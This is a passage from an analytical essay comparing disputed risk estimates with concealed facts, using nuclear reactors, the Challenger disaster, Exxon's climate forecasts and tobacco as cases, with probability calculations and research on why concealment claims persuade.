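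Rasmussen's team had little data on such failures. The fourth appendix, on common-mode failures, covers "bounding techniques". In one of them, the analyst calculates the probability of failure assuming that the parts fail independently, then assuming that they always fail together, and takes a value in between. For the two pumps, those limits are one in 10,000 and one in 100. Their geometric mean, one in 1,000, may be a sensible compromise, but it is not an observed failure rate.

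Analysts also had to use judgment to estimate the chance that an operator under stress would misread a gauge or leave a valve closed. Even for ordinary parts, some failure rates came from other industries, where conditions were different. The team also analysed only two plants in detail and applied the results to a hundred. A fault tree is a good way to find weak points in a design, but the final figure is only as reliable as its inputs, and it can badly understate the risk if the analyst leaves out an important path to failure.

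### Two hundred reactor-years without an accident

Commercial reactors of the type Rasmussen's team studied had run for roughly 200 reactor-years without a core melt. Judging how strongly that record supported the official estimate requires a pessimistic rate for comparison. The engineers' claim of certainty did not include one, so this report assumes one melt in 1,000 reactor-years.

If accidents happen independently at a constant rate *r*, the probability of none in *n* reactor-years is approximately e^(−*rn*). At one in 20,000, the probability of 200 reactor-years without a meltdown is e^(−0.01), or 0.99. At one in 1,000, it is e^(−0.2), or 0.82. The clean record therefore favoured the official figure by only about 1.2 to 1 (0.99/0.82), so it should hardly have changed anyone's mind. Luce's twelve years favoured it by only about 1.01 to 1.

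By the same formula, an accident is certain eventually at any constant rate above zero if reactors run forever, so even Rasmussen could have agreed with the engineers that one was a matter of time. They disagreed about how soon. A hundred reactors running for 30 years would produce 3,000 reactor-years, and the chance of at least one meltdown in that time is 14% at the official rate and 95% at the pessimistic one. For their warning to hold within a reactor's working life, the engineers needed a rate close to the pessimistic one, and a list of defects could not establish it.

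### The Lewis review

Strong criticism of the Reactor Safety Study led the regulator to set up an outside review in 1977 under the physicist Harold Lewis. Its members included Frank von Hippel, a physicist who had criticised the study, and Walter Loewenstein of the Electric Power Research Institute, the utilities' research body. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, approved of the method but judged that Rasmussen's team had placed too much confidence in its results.

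Lewis explained the central finding on television, in The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*. He said his group had no reason to believe that the study overstated or understated the risk of an accident, but was sure that Rasmussen's team had "greatly understated the uncertainty". According to a summary by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the reviewers also found that the study was hard to follow, which hindered outside experts' attempts to check it, and that Rasmussen's staff had ignored or evaded some good criticisms.

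In January 1979 the regulator withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary, which had presented the low probabilities as far more certain than the data justified. In a passage quoted by the anti-nuclear group WISE International, the regulator also said it did "not regard as reliable" the study's estimate of the overall risk of reactor accidents.

Some in the industry thought the reviewers had gone too far. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* agreed that the error range was too narrow by a factor of 13, but argued that the study's central figure was probably 12 times too high. *WASH-1400*, a 1981 paper in *Nuclear Technology*, cites an Electric Power Research Institute report that concluded the uncertainty was perhaps understated, but not necessarily "greatly".

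The Lewis review vindicated those who had doubted the precision of the official estimate, but not the General Electric engineers' claim that an accident was certain. If the true rate could be ten times higher or lower than Rasmussen's, it would lie between one in 2,000 and one in 200,000 reactor-years. Over the 3,000 reactor-years in the earlier example, the chance of at least one core melt would then be between about 1.5% and 78%. With a range that wide, nobody could honestly promise the public that a serious accident would or would not happen.

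### Three Mile Island as evidence

On 28 March 1979, about ten weeks after the regulator's announcement, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A relief valve had stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators misunderstood what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling water, which made the accident much worse.

American commercial reactors had by then run for roughly 450 reactor-years, including the 200 above. The probability of at least one core melt in that time is 1 − e^(−*rn*), which is about 0.022 at the official rate and 0.36 at the pessimistic one.

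| Record | Probability at 1 in 20,000 | Probability at 1 in 1,000 | Rate favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 reactor-years, no core melt | 0.99 | 0.82 | 1 in 20,000, by 1.2 to 1 |
| 450 reactor-years, at least one core melt | 0.022 | 0.36 | 1 in 1,000, by 16 to 1 |

The ratio stays close to 16 for any count between 400 and 500 reactor-years, so the exact number hardly matters. A single accident was therefore much stronger evidence than all the earlier years without one.

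The ratio of 16 to 1 multiplies whatever odds a person gave the higher rate beforehand. Someone who had thought the official rate ten times more likely to be right should now lean slightly towards the higher one, while someone who had thought it a hundred times more likely should still prefer the official rate by about six to one. One accident is also compatible with many other rates. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about one in 80 to one in 18,000 reactor-years, which only just excludes Rasmussen's figure.

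Whether the accident counts as a core melt is also a matter of judgment, because Rasmussen's team had mostly considered melts that breached the steel vessel around the core, and at Three Mile Island the vessel held. ASME's *Three Mile Island*, a history from the American mechanical engineers' society, reports that very little radioactive material escaped and that nobody has attributed any deaths to the accident. The accident was evidence that cores melt more often than Rasmussen had estimated, but it did not support Minor's fear for all life on the planet and, if anything, suggested that a containment could work.

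The accident at Three Mile Island did not confirm the engineers' list of defects either. Babcock & Wilcox had supplied the reactor, which was a different type from General Electric's, so the cracked spargers and control-rod drives played no part. The accident did support the engineers' broader point that equipment faults and human error could combine. The regulator had licensed the plant with several safety issues unresolved and had paid too little attention to training operators. But Rasmussen's team had also identified small leaks and human error as important causes of accidents, and the Lewis review had criticized the regulator, months before Three Mile Island, for giving them too little priority.

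The three engineers drew attention again in 2011, when three reactors with an early General Electric containment design melted down at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan. The engineers had warned in 1976 that this design might not withstand the forces released when a pipe broke. At Fukushima, a tsunami flooded the electrical equipment and disabled the backup power for several reactors at once. This was closer to the shared failure Pollard had feared at Indian Point than to a pipe break.

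## Warnings that are both: hidden estimates and overruled objections

In 1976 General Electric assured advisers to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) that it was hiding nothing from the regulator, but it kept the Reed Report, an internal study of its reactors, from the public. Critics suspected that the report would vindicate the three engineers who had resigned that February. If the report contained a frank estimate of the danger, the dispute over the risk would also have been a case of concealment.

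A company can mislead people by hiding a risk estimate, even a mistaken one. Suppose the battery company tells buyers that the odds of a fire are one in a million per year, but its staff estimated one in ten thousand in an internal memo. If managers read the memo and kept quiet, the company has misled its buyers, because they would want to know that its own staff estimated the risk at a hundred times the advertised figure.

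How much the memo proves depends on who wrote it and who accepted it. A company with twenty engineers may have twenty estimates, and a leaker can pick the highest. The memo shows what the company believed if the chief executive used its figure to decide how much fire insurance to buy, but it shows only that the staff disagreed if one engineer wrote down a figure that nobody else believed.

### What General Electric wrote about its own reactors

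In the fall of 1974, General Electric's chairman, Reginald Jones, asked a senior vice president, Charles Reed, how the company could make its boiling water reactors more competitive. Reed's task force had nine experienced scientists and engineers, seven of them from outside the nuclear division. Their main report was about 140 pages long, and ten supporting reports added 713 pages, according to a legal memorandum by General Electric (1978).

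Reed's team mostly cared about availability, the share of time a plant can produce power. Reed told Congress that one utility's large nuclear plants were available roughly 72% of the time, compared with 98.5% for General Electric's turbine generators. The team's report, General Electric's *Nuclear Reactor Study* (1975), opens by giving cheaper electricity as the goal.

The team wrote that the design of the BWR-6, the company's newest reactor, was incomplete and poorly integrated because it had evolved in reaction to competitors' offers and regulatory requirements. It also warned that the reactor might have to run at as little as 80% of its intended power for part of each fuel cycle, and that parts inside the core might not last 40 years. These criticisms appear in a 1987 NRC staff evaluation.

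The most serious safety problem concerned the containment, where steam released in an accident would rush into a pool of water and condense. Severe vibrations at two German plants in 1972, and tests that began the next year, had shown that this process put extra loads on the structure. Reed's team expected that General Electric would have to redesign two older types of containment and modify plants that already had them. The concern was well founded. Former General Electric employees were also raising it at the time, and plant owners later strengthened their containments.

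But the Reed Report contained no hidden estimate of the odds of an accident. Unlike the Reactor Safety Study, it did not calculate how often a core would melt. Two NRC staff members who read it in 1976 noted that it did not analyse how much the problems mattered for safety. Reed's team had written that "this study was not a safety review" and that it had found no reason to think the plants were failing to meet safety requirements.

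### Twelve years in the files

The NRC's chairman first heard of the study in a casual conversation with General Electric officials at San Francisco airport in August 1975. After the three engineers implied to Congress that the study contained undisclosed safety issues, the company let the two NRC staff members read it in the company's Washington offices. The NRC did not keep a copy, partly because its general counsel saw a risk of leaks. It first obtained a copy in January 1979, under a confidentiality agreement, after opponents of the proposed Black Fox plant in Oklahoma sought the study for a licensing hearing.

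In October 1980 the NRC voted to publish the report, and General Electric sued eight days later. In *General Electric Company v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Judge Posner (1984) rejected most of the company's arguments. He wrote that one law it relied on existed to protect commercial rights in new ideas, "not to prevent the disclosure of embarrassing, because self-critical, information". But he sent the case back because the NRC had devoted only one short sentence to whether publication would hurt the company's competitive position. He added that General Electric had perhaps already won "by sheer litigation delay".

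The NRC then changed its mind and voted in July 1986 to keep the report private, because it wanted companies to carry out similar studies and share the results with it. This is a reasonable argument for secrecy. Posner had pointed out that the NRC could subpoena whatever it needed, but it can't subpoena a study that was never written, and a company may not write one if it expects its self-criticism to be published.

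A lawsuit between General Electric and the owners of the Zimmer plant in Ohio ended the secrecy. Excerpts from the Reed Report reached a newspaper, and General Electric published the whole report at a press conference on 24 July 1987, according to NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (1987). That year the Cleveland Plain Dealer cited company memos in which engineers reportedly asked General Electric to stop selling certain reactors because they were unsafe, according to the catalogue of IRE, an association of investigative journalists. If the newspaper described those memos accurately, they are better evidence of an internal safety objection than the Reed Report.

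### Whom the secrecy kept ignorant

General Electric knew what its experts thought and fought to keep their report private. Whether this concealed a danger depends on what people outside the company already knew.

The charge is weakest if the regulator is the supposed victim. When the NRC reread the report in 1987, it concluded that its staff had already known about every safety issue in it. The NRC had a motive to reach this conclusion, since some newspapers had implied that it had conspired with General Electric. Its earlier checks had also been thin. The two staff members had spent two days on the report in 1976, and in 1978 the NRC reviewed a list of 25 issues that General Electric's own licensing staff had drawn up. In 1987 it identified six more safety-significant issues in the report, though it said it had known about those too.

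The public has a better complaint, because people living near a reactor could have learned about the containment problem from the congressional hearings but could not read the manufacturer's own criticisms in full. Utilities had a commercial reason to want the report, since a reactor limited to 80% power earns less.

The Reed Report therefore supports the charge that General Electric hid its frank opinion of its product, but not the charge that it hid dangers from the regulator. The report also partly supports the three engineers, because experts who had not resigned shared several of their worries. But it does not show that an accident was certain. The argument continued after the report was published. In 1989 Anna Harlowe petitioned the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, complaining that General Electric's next reactor design still had many of the shortcomings listed in the report. The commission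 denied her petition.

### Challenger: a forecast that managers overruled

On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven astronauts. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets that two rubber O-rings should have sealed. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, had warned about the seals six months earlier, in a memo of 31 July 1985 to its vice president for engineering, Robert Lund. He wrote that if a recent seal failure happened again in one of the main booster joints, it would be "a jump ball" whether the joint held. If it did not hold, he expected "loss of human life". Boisjoly asked for a team to fix the problem but did not take his warning to the public.

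In a three-hour teleconference with NASA on the evening before the launch, Thiokol's engineers argued for a delay because freezing weather was forecast. They thought cold rubber would seal too slowly, and recommended waiting for at least 53°F, the temperature of the coldest previous launch. NASA's booster managers attacked the evidence. Thiokol asked for a break, during which Thiokol executive Jerald Mason told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol's managers then recommended a launch, over the objections of Boisjoly and his colleagues. A University of Waterloo statistics text uses the teleconference as a teaching example.

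The engineers had better evidence than they presented. The discussion of temperature centred on the seven earlier flights with damaged seals. One of these had launched at 53°F and another at 75°F, so temperature seemed to make little difference. But that comparison left out the flights without damage. All four flights at 63°F or below had damaged seals, compared with three of the twenty at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance of the four coldest flights all being among the seven with damage was about 1 in 300. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the cutoff between cold and warm was chosen after the results were known.

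In 1989 three statisticians, Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley, used records of the earlier flights to estimate the probability of a catastrophic joint failure. Their estimate was at least 13% at 31°F, their figure for the launch temperature, and 2% at 60°F. The estimate for 31°F is uncertain because no shuttle had launched near that temperature before. Still, the results suggest that waiting for a warmer day would have removed most of the risk from the joints.

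No one at the teleconference had such a number. According to IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster*, NASA described the risk of the shuttle as a whole in words rather than probabilities, and made calculations only for certain subsystems. Boisjoly's managers therefore overruled a forecast based on engineering judgment, and there was no official estimate of 13% for them to hide.

### Feynman's two sets of odds

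The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, asked people at NASA how likely they were to lose a shuttle on any given flight. His *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* reports answers from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, with the higher estimates coming from working engineers and the lower ones from managers. He pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

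Engineers disagreed among themselves. For failures of the main engines alone, Feynman reported that engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center estimated 1 in 300, engineers at the manufacturer estimated 1 in 10,000, and NASA's managers again said 1 in 100,000. Anyone who had leaked only the Marshall figure would have hidden the disagreement among engineers.

Before Challenger's last flight, the shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew. The chance of such a record is 0.99^24, or 0.79, at the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100, and almost 1 at the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000, so the record favoured the managers by only about 1.3 to 1. After the 25th flight failed, the full record favoured the engineers by almost 800 to 1. This is far stronger evidence than Three Mile Island provided against the official estimate for reactors. NASA eventually lost two of its 135 shuttle missions,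 or about one in 68, which is close to the engineers' estimate.

These odds describe an average flight, so they do not show how dangerous it was to launch on one cold morning. An official who accepted odds of 1 in 100 could still have approved most launches and refused that one.

### How a technical dispute came to look like a cover-up

President Reagan appointed William Rogers, a former secretary of state, to lead the investigation. Less than two weeks after the accident, Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, told the Rogers Commission in a closed session that his company's engineers had opposed the launch. He spoke up after a NASA manager gave what McDonald considered a misleading account of the teleconference.

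The commission found that the senior officials who approved the launch had not heard about Thiokol's original recommendation or its engineers' continuing opposition. Managers at Marshall knew of both but had not passed them on. The commission thought it highly unlikely that the senior officials would have launched if they had known all the facts.

Because of this finding, the public did not need to understand rubber seals to ask and answer who knew about the objection and who kept quiet. On the night of the teleconference, the engineers had argued from incomplete data that the seals might fail. After the accident, people could easily remember them as having known that the seals would fail, and the managers as having hidden it.

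The commission's findings only partly support that version. The commission also concluded that an August 1985 briefing at NASA headquarters had described the damage to the seals in enough detail to require action before the next flight. Some people at headquarters therefore knew about the damage, though the officials who approved the launch did not know about the objection.

### Vaughan's objection and the replies to it

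In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that no one at NASA had knowingly hidden a lethal risk. She had expected to find managers breaking safety rules to stay on schedule, but found that they had largely followed the rules.

Vaughan traced the decision back to 1981, when the second shuttle flight returned with a damaged seal. Engineers and managers studied the damage, worked out how much a seal could survive, and decided the damage was within the safety margin. As more damage appeared, they accepted that too, and reported their reasoning in formal reviews. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance, in which people gradually come to treat as normal what they would once have treated as a warning. Thiokol's engineers had joined in these decisions, so at the teleconference NASA's managers heard them contradict their own earlier analyses using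 data that looked weak. Once Thiokol had withdrawn its objection, the managers considered the matter settled at their level, and their procedures did not clearly require them to report it.

One can still argue that the managers at Marshall concealed a fact, which was the objection itself. They knew that the booster's manufacturer had first advised against launching, even if they did not believe the seals would fail. They had also imposed a formal restriction on launches in the summer of 1985 because of the seals, then waived it for each flight without senior officials knowing. Vaughan explains why the managers thought their silence was normal, but the astronauts still had just as much reason to want the information.

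Vaughan is more convincing than anyone who claims that managers knowingly sent the crew to their deaths. Her account is less convincing as a defence of keeping the disagreement from senior officials. Whether that silence was concealment depends on whether a person can hide something without intending to deceive, a question people skip when they call it a "cover-up".

In *NASA, Morton Thiokol Must Rethink Risk*, Boisjoly argued that neither organisation had adequately changed its approach to risk since the accident. This later criticism was mainly about how people judged the danger, and it could be true even if every manager had reported every objection.

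### Exxon's private forecasts

Exxon's hidden material did include numbers. In 2015 journalists discovered internal memos indicating that the company had known since the late 1970s that its products could cause global warming. Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections*, checked how accurate the company's forecasts had been.

Supran and colleagues collected every available projection of global temperature that the company's scientists had recorded between 1977 and 2003. The scientists had modelled many, but not all, of these projections themselves, according to the abstract reproduced in Skeptical Science's *New paper* (2023). The researchers turned the graphs into data and compared them with the warming that followed. They first compared temperature over time. They also compared warming relative to the heating effect of greenhouse gases and other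 influences, so that forecasters who misjudged future emissions but understood the climate would still score well.

Between 63% and 83% of the projections were accurate. They averaged 0.20°C of warming per decade, plus or minus 0.04°C. Supran and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score. A perfect forecast scores 100%, and one no better than assuming zero warming scores 0%. A projection that misses the observed rate of warming by 28% scores 72%, which was the company's average. The projections that the NASA scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38% and 66%.

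In public, the company stressed doubt. In 2000, after a merger had made it ExxonMobil, it ran a newspaper advertisement titled "Unsettled Science". In *New study in 'Science' puts a number on what Exxon knew* (2023), a press release from the German climate institute PIK, Supran accused the company of exaggerating uncertainties, criticising climate models and pretending not to know when human-caused warming would become measurable.

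The charge of concealment does not depend on the forecasts' impressive accuracy. If the scientists had forecast twice as much warming as occurred, the company would still have misled people by privately relying on that forecast while publicly dismissing it. But the accuracy does show that the company had good information, which makes it harder to excuse the public statements as the product of poor science.

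*Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Rahmstorf, Supran and Oreskes, 2023), a conference summary of the same work, claims that by the 1980s the company "already knew how much global warming" its products were likely to cause. "Knew" is a strong word for a forecast that nobody could yet check. The company had good reason to take its figures seriously, because independent models gave similar results, but it could honestly have doubted them. It could still have published the figures along with its doubts.

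Exxon's forecasts were not all secret, either. Its scientists published some of them in journals, and governments and universities produced similar ones, so the public could learn about the danger without seeing Exxon's internal papers. As with tobacco, those papers mainly added evidence of what the company thought while it was expressing doubt. In 1982, for example, an Exxon manager circulated a climate primer widely to the company's management, with instructions not to distribute it outside the company. The primer is better evidence of what managers had received than a forecast known only to a few scientists.

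ExxonMobil denies that it misled the public. In 2019 it won a fraud case brought by the state of New York, but that case concerned what the company told investors about the future costs of climate regulation, so the verdict does not settle whether its public statements about climate science were honest.

### Three ways a disputed risk can involve a hidden fact

Critics have the strongest case that a company hid an estimate when they can compare it with the company's public statements, as Exxon's critics can. In the case of the Reed Report, critics could show that General Electric's experts had privately criticised its reactors, but they had no accident estimate to compare with the company's public assurances.

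An insider who claims that managers kept an objection from the decision-makers has to show who had the authority to decide and what they heard. The company can answer that the decision-makers heard the objection and overruled it. If so, nobody hid it from them, even if their decision was terrible. The company may still have hidden the objection from others who faced the danger, such as a shuttle's crew or people living near a reactor.

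A disaster can lead people to mistake an earlier honest disagreement for a cover-up, so records from before the disaster are especially valuable. Boisjoly's memo shows that he did not invent his fears after the accident, but not how often similar warnings come to nothing. Suppose engineers object to 100 of 1,000 launches, and ten launches fail, all among those 100. The objections were excellent evidence, because every launch that failed had drawn one. Yet 90 of them came before safe flights, and few people would ever investigate whether managers had passed those on.

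## Why a hidden fact persuades more readily than a risk estimate

A concealment claim often leaves the public with an easier question than a risk-judgment claim does, as it did after the Challenger accident. Five premises support the further conclusion that it also persuades people more readily:

1. People can check a document without technical expertise.
2. Concealment suggests intent and gives people someone to blame.
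3. A company's own words count heavily against it.
4. Opposing experts can cancel out a risk estimate.
5. A disaster that has not happened leaves an insider with no event to point to.

Researchers have mostly studied these premises one at a time, using subjects such as car accidents, nuclear plants and unemployment figures. No published experiment seems to have compared how many people believe a warning when one group hears about a hidden fact and another hears about a disputed estimate for the same product. Pollsters also don't seem to have asked the public in 2025 or 2026 which kind of warning it would sooner believe from an AI company's employee. The evidence is therefore indirect, and some of it suggests that a hidden fact does not persuade more readily.

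### Reading a memo and reading a fault tree

Yeaman wrote in a 1963 memo that nicotine was addictive, and Sandefur testified in 1994 that it was not. Anyone who read both statements could see the conflict. Checking Rasmussen's estimate of the odds of a core melt took far more work, and even the specialists on the Lewis review found his study hard to follow.

Most people rely on reporters, courts or legislators to check both kinds of claim. A document helps these intermediaries too, because a reporter with no scientific training can ask the people named on a memo whether they received it.

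A document also makes the insider's character less important. The wording of the Brown and Williamson papers, for example, did not depend on who had copied them. The sociologists Mary Bernstein and James Jasper, in *Interests and Credibility* (1996), linked whistleblowers' credibility in technological conflicts to the interests others believe they have. An employer can call a critic bitter or ambitious, and listeners who have only the critic's judgment may reasonably hesitate.

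However, understanding what a document shows can take expertise. DeNoble's reports stated that nicotine was a reinforcer in rats, and a reader had to know some psychology to see that this fell short of proving addiction. Someone who read the Reed Report without knowing what the regulator already knew could have mistaken familiar problems for secrets. Recognizing a flat contradiction, like the one between Yeaman and Sandefur, takes little expertise, but deciding whether a technical memo reveals a hidden danger can take as much as checking a risk estimate.

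### What a resignation and a memo each do to a belief

Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence, shows roughly how much more persuasive a hidden fact can be than a risk estimate. The listener converts their initial probability that a claim is true into odds, then multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

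Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that a new product is highly dangerous, which is odds of 1 to 4. One of the company's researchers then resigns and says she is worried about the danger. Worried people also leave companies whose products are fairly safe, so the listener considers her resignation only 1.5 times as likely if the product is highly dangerous as if it isn't. The odds rise to 1.5 to 4, a probability of about 27%.

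The listener also thinks there is a 20% chance that the company hid an important fact. Someone then leaks an authentic memo that seems to prove it. Companies with nothing to hide seldom produce such memos, so the listener considers this one 25 times as likely if the company hid something as if it didn't. The odds rise from 0.25 to 6.25, and the probability rises from 20% to about 86%.

| Evidence | Claim | Probability before | Likelihood ratio | Probability after |
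|---|---|---|---|---|
| A worried researcher resigns | The danger is high | 20% | 1.5 | 27% |
| An authentic memo leaks | The company hid an important fact | 20% | 25 | 86% |

These figures are only illustrative. A listener who moves from "they almost certainly hid something" to "it is almost certainly dangerous" has made a mistake, because the two claims are different.

The memo may still be evidence of the danger if companies hide things more often when the danger is high. Suppose this company would hide an important fact with a probability of 40% if the danger is high and 15% if it is low. Those figures match the listener's initial 20% probability that the company is hiding such a fact, since 0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.2. The memo then raises the probability of high danger from 20% to about 37%, a larger increase than the resignation produced. But if the company is secretive by habit and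 the two figures are 24% and 19%, the memo raises it only to about 23%.

The calculation also depends on the memo being authentic. Suppose a genuine memo of this kind would surface in 25% of cases where a company had hidden something and in 1% of cases where it had not. If there is a further 4% chance in either case that someone forges one, the likelihood ratio falls from 25 to about 5.8, and the probability of concealment after the leak falls from 86% to 59%.

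If each resignation multiplies the odds of high danger by 1.5, eight would multiply them by 1.5^8, or about 26, as long as each person had reached the conclusion independently. Eight colleagues who read the same studies and discussed them for a year did not reach their conclusions independently, so the eighth resignation may add very little evidence.

### Intent and blame

People judge a harm to be worse when they think someone meant it. In *Intentional Harms Are Worse, Even When They're Not* (2013), the psychologists Daniel Ames and Susan Fiske had participants read about identical harms caused either on purpose or by accident. Participants rated the intended harm as greater. They also gave higher estimates of its financial cost, even when the researchers rewarded accuracy. Ames and Fiske traced the effect to a desire to blame.

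Managers who suppress a study of a danger intend to mislead, but they may not intend harm. They may want to avoid lawsuits and hope that nobody gets hurt. A listener who is angry about the deception may not make that distinction. An engineer who disputes a manager's honest estimate can point only to a possible mistake.

Concealment can also damage trust in whatever the company says next. In *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*, Slovic (1993) argued that distrust, rather than public ignorance or irrationality, drives many conflicts over risk. Slovic surveyed people on how much each of 45 hypothetical news events about a nuclear power plant would raise or lower their trust in its managers. Bad news had a much stronger effect than good news, and covering up a problem was among the most damaging events. However, people were predicting their reactions to one event at a time, and may react less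 strongly to a real story that competes with others.

Distrust can then change how dangerous people think something is. *Agency Communication, Community Outrage, and Perception of Risk* (Sandman, Miller and colleagues, 1993) reports three experiments with invented news stories about a government agency handling a local hazard. In the first two, readers rated the risk higher when the story described public meetings full of distrust and controversy, even though the risk information was the same. This may be partly reasonable, because an agency that ignores residents may also be careless about the hazard. But a story about bad conduct can also make people more afraid without telling them anything new about the danger.

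One problem for this premise is that people can blame a company or its executives without changing their beliefs about the product. A person can despise a cigarette company and go on smoking, or conclude that one dishonest executive should go but that the product is fine. A company can even benefit from the blame by dismissing the executive and continuing to sell the product.

### What antismoking campaigns found

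Antismoking advertisements come closest to a test outside the laboratory, because some accuse cigarette companies of deceit and others warn about disease. *Evaluation of antismoking advertising campaigns* (Goldman and Glantz, 1998) reviewed 186 focus groups with more than 1,500 children and adults, which advertising agencies had run for campaigns in California, Massachusetts and Michigan. Participants discussed 118 advertisements that had aired and others that remained concepts. Glantz was the professor who had received Brown and Williamson's papers from "Mr. Butts", so he already had strong views about the industry.

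Of the eight advertising strategies the review identified, participants found attacks on the industry's manipulation and warnings about secondhand smoke the most effective. Messages about addiction and quitting could work alongside those two, but messages about long-term health effects did not work. This fits the idea that people who dismiss a distant risk of disease still dislike being deceived.

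But the focus groups recorded what people said about an advertisement, not whether they smoked less afterwards. Warnings about secondhand smoke also did well without accusing anyone of keeping a secret. These warnings and the attacks on the industry may have in common that someone is imposing a harm on people who did not agree to it.

The national "truth" campaign provides evidence about behaviour. The American Legacy Foundation, created by the tobacco companies' settlement with 46 states, launched the campaign in 2000. *Evidence of a dose-response relationship between 'truth' antismoking ads and youth smoking* (Farrelly, Davis and colleagues, 2005) used a survey of about 50,000 students each spring from 1997 to 2002 to compare smoking rates with the amount of "truth" advertising that each of 210 television markets had received. If the advertisements worked, smoking should have fallen most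 where they aired most often.

Smoking among the students fell from 25.3% in 1999 to 18.0% in 2002. Farrelly and colleagues estimated that without the campaign the rate would have been 19.6%, according to CrimeSolutions, a US government database of evaluated programmes. The campaign therefore accounted for 1.6 points of the 7.3-point fall, or about 22%, which meant roughly 300,000 fewer young smokers.

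The researchers adjusted for cigarette prices, state spending on tobacco control, and students' backgrounds, but nobody had assigned the advertising to markets at random. Smoking was already falling by 3.2% a year before the campaign began, and it fell by 6.8% a year afterwards. Local laws or school programmes could have caused some of the faster decline.

A bigger difficulty is that the advertisements mixed accusation with health facts. In one of the best known, young people piled 1,200 body bags outside a tobacco company's headquarters to represent a day's deaths from smoking. The death toll was a public statistic, and placing the bags there put the blame on the company. In *US campaign contributes to 7% fall in smoking among teenagers*, published in the medical journal *BMJ*, Gottlieb (2005) even described the campaign as emphasising health effects. The results cannot separate the effect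 of the death toll from the effect of the blame.

Other studies leave the same gap. In *The Impact of National Smoking Prevention Campaigns on Tobacco-Related Beliefs*, Davis, Farrelly and colleagues (2009) followed young people who had seen "truth" or "Think. Don't Smoke", a campaign sponsored by the tobacco industry. Those who remembered "truth" were less likely to start smoking, while those who remembered the industry's advertisements were more likely to intend to smoke soon. But young people who already disliked smoking may have paid more attention to "truth". A 2008 review cited by the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids concluded that industry campaigns failed because they avoided two powerful themes, industry manipulation and health effects. Goldman and Glantz, however, had put long-term health effects among the least effective messages.

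California's earlier campaign has a similar problem. According to the US National Academies, it began in 1990 and relied largely on attacks on the industry to discourage young people from smoking. The state's adult smoking rate fell from 22.7% in 1989 to 18% in 1993. But the ballot measure that funded the campaign also raised cigarette taxes, and higher prices reduce smoking whether or not a campaign persuades anyone.

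The effect of "truth" may not have lasted, either. *Exploring How Exposure to Truth and State-Sponsored Anti-Tobacco Media Campaigns Affect Smoking* found no link between seeing the advertisements in the last year of high school and starting to smoke by age 19 or 20. Its researchers suggested that television campaigns may prevent smoking only in the short term, and that young people were moving to social media.

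These results carry over poorly to a new technology such as AI. By 2000 almost every American had heard that smoking causes cancer, so the advertisements assigned blame for a danger the audience already accepted. An insider who exposes a cover-up at an AI company speaks to people who disagree about whether the danger exists. A teenager could also respond to "truth" by refusing a cigarette, while someone who believes an AI insider can do little alone except vote, complain or stop using a product. The campaigns are fairly good evidence that exposing deceit can help change how people behave towards a known danger, but weak evidence that it persuades people to believe in a disputed one.

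### A company's own words in front of a jury

A company has good reason not to write that its product is dangerous, so when it writes this, people tend to take it as an admission. The same words from a critic would be less convincing, because the critic might already have wanted to believe them.

Viscusi (2000), in *Corporate Risk Analysis*, found that a company's documents can count against it even when they record sensible behaviour. He gave almost 500 jury-eligible people an account of a car accident, and varied whether and how the manufacturer had compared the cost of a safety improvement with its benefits. The mock jurors punished companies that had made the comparison, even when it met the standards government regulators use.

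Jurors also punished a company more when it had put a higher value on human life. A manufacturer that values a life at $6 million will pay for more safety features than one that values it at $3 million, so jurors should, if anything, treat it more leniently. Instead, they seem to have used the company's figure as a starting point for the award, so a higher figure led to a higher award.

Viscusi saw the same reaction in real trials. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury ordered General Motors to pay $4.8 billion in punitive damages over severe burns to passengers in a Chevrolet Malibu, partly because the company had analysed the cost of preventing such fires. Another jury awarded $250 million against Chrysler after six-year-old Sergio Jimenez died when the rear door of a minivan opened in a crash. Chrysler had estimated that a stronger latch would cost $100,000 for tooling plus 50 cents per vehicle.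 Viscusi thought jurors would compare the 50 cents with the dead child and ignore how unlikely such an accident was.

The Chrysler case is a poor example of jurors punishing a sound analysis. Repairing the latch on a million minivans would have cost $600,000. Regulators value preventing a single death at millions of dollars, so the repair would have been worthwhile if it had saved even one life. Chrysler argued that the latch posed no significant risk, and the jury could reasonably have doubted that without objecting to cost-benefit analysis.

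The experiment is more of a problem for anyone who treats an internal document as proof of concealment, because the mock jurors were reacting to a company that had weighed money against safety, not one that had hidden a fact. MacCoun, in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, found the result unsurprising after the public outcry over the Ford Pinto, a small car whose fuel tank could catch fire in a rear collision. Ford had decided, based on a cost-benefit analysis, not to make an eleven-dollar safety change. However, in *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991), the legal scholar Gary Schwartz pointed out that Ford had prepared its most notorious cost-benefit document for the federal regulator, and that it concerned fires after rollovers in American cars generally, not rear collisions in Pintos. Many people mistook this argument about a proposed regulation for a guilty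 secret.

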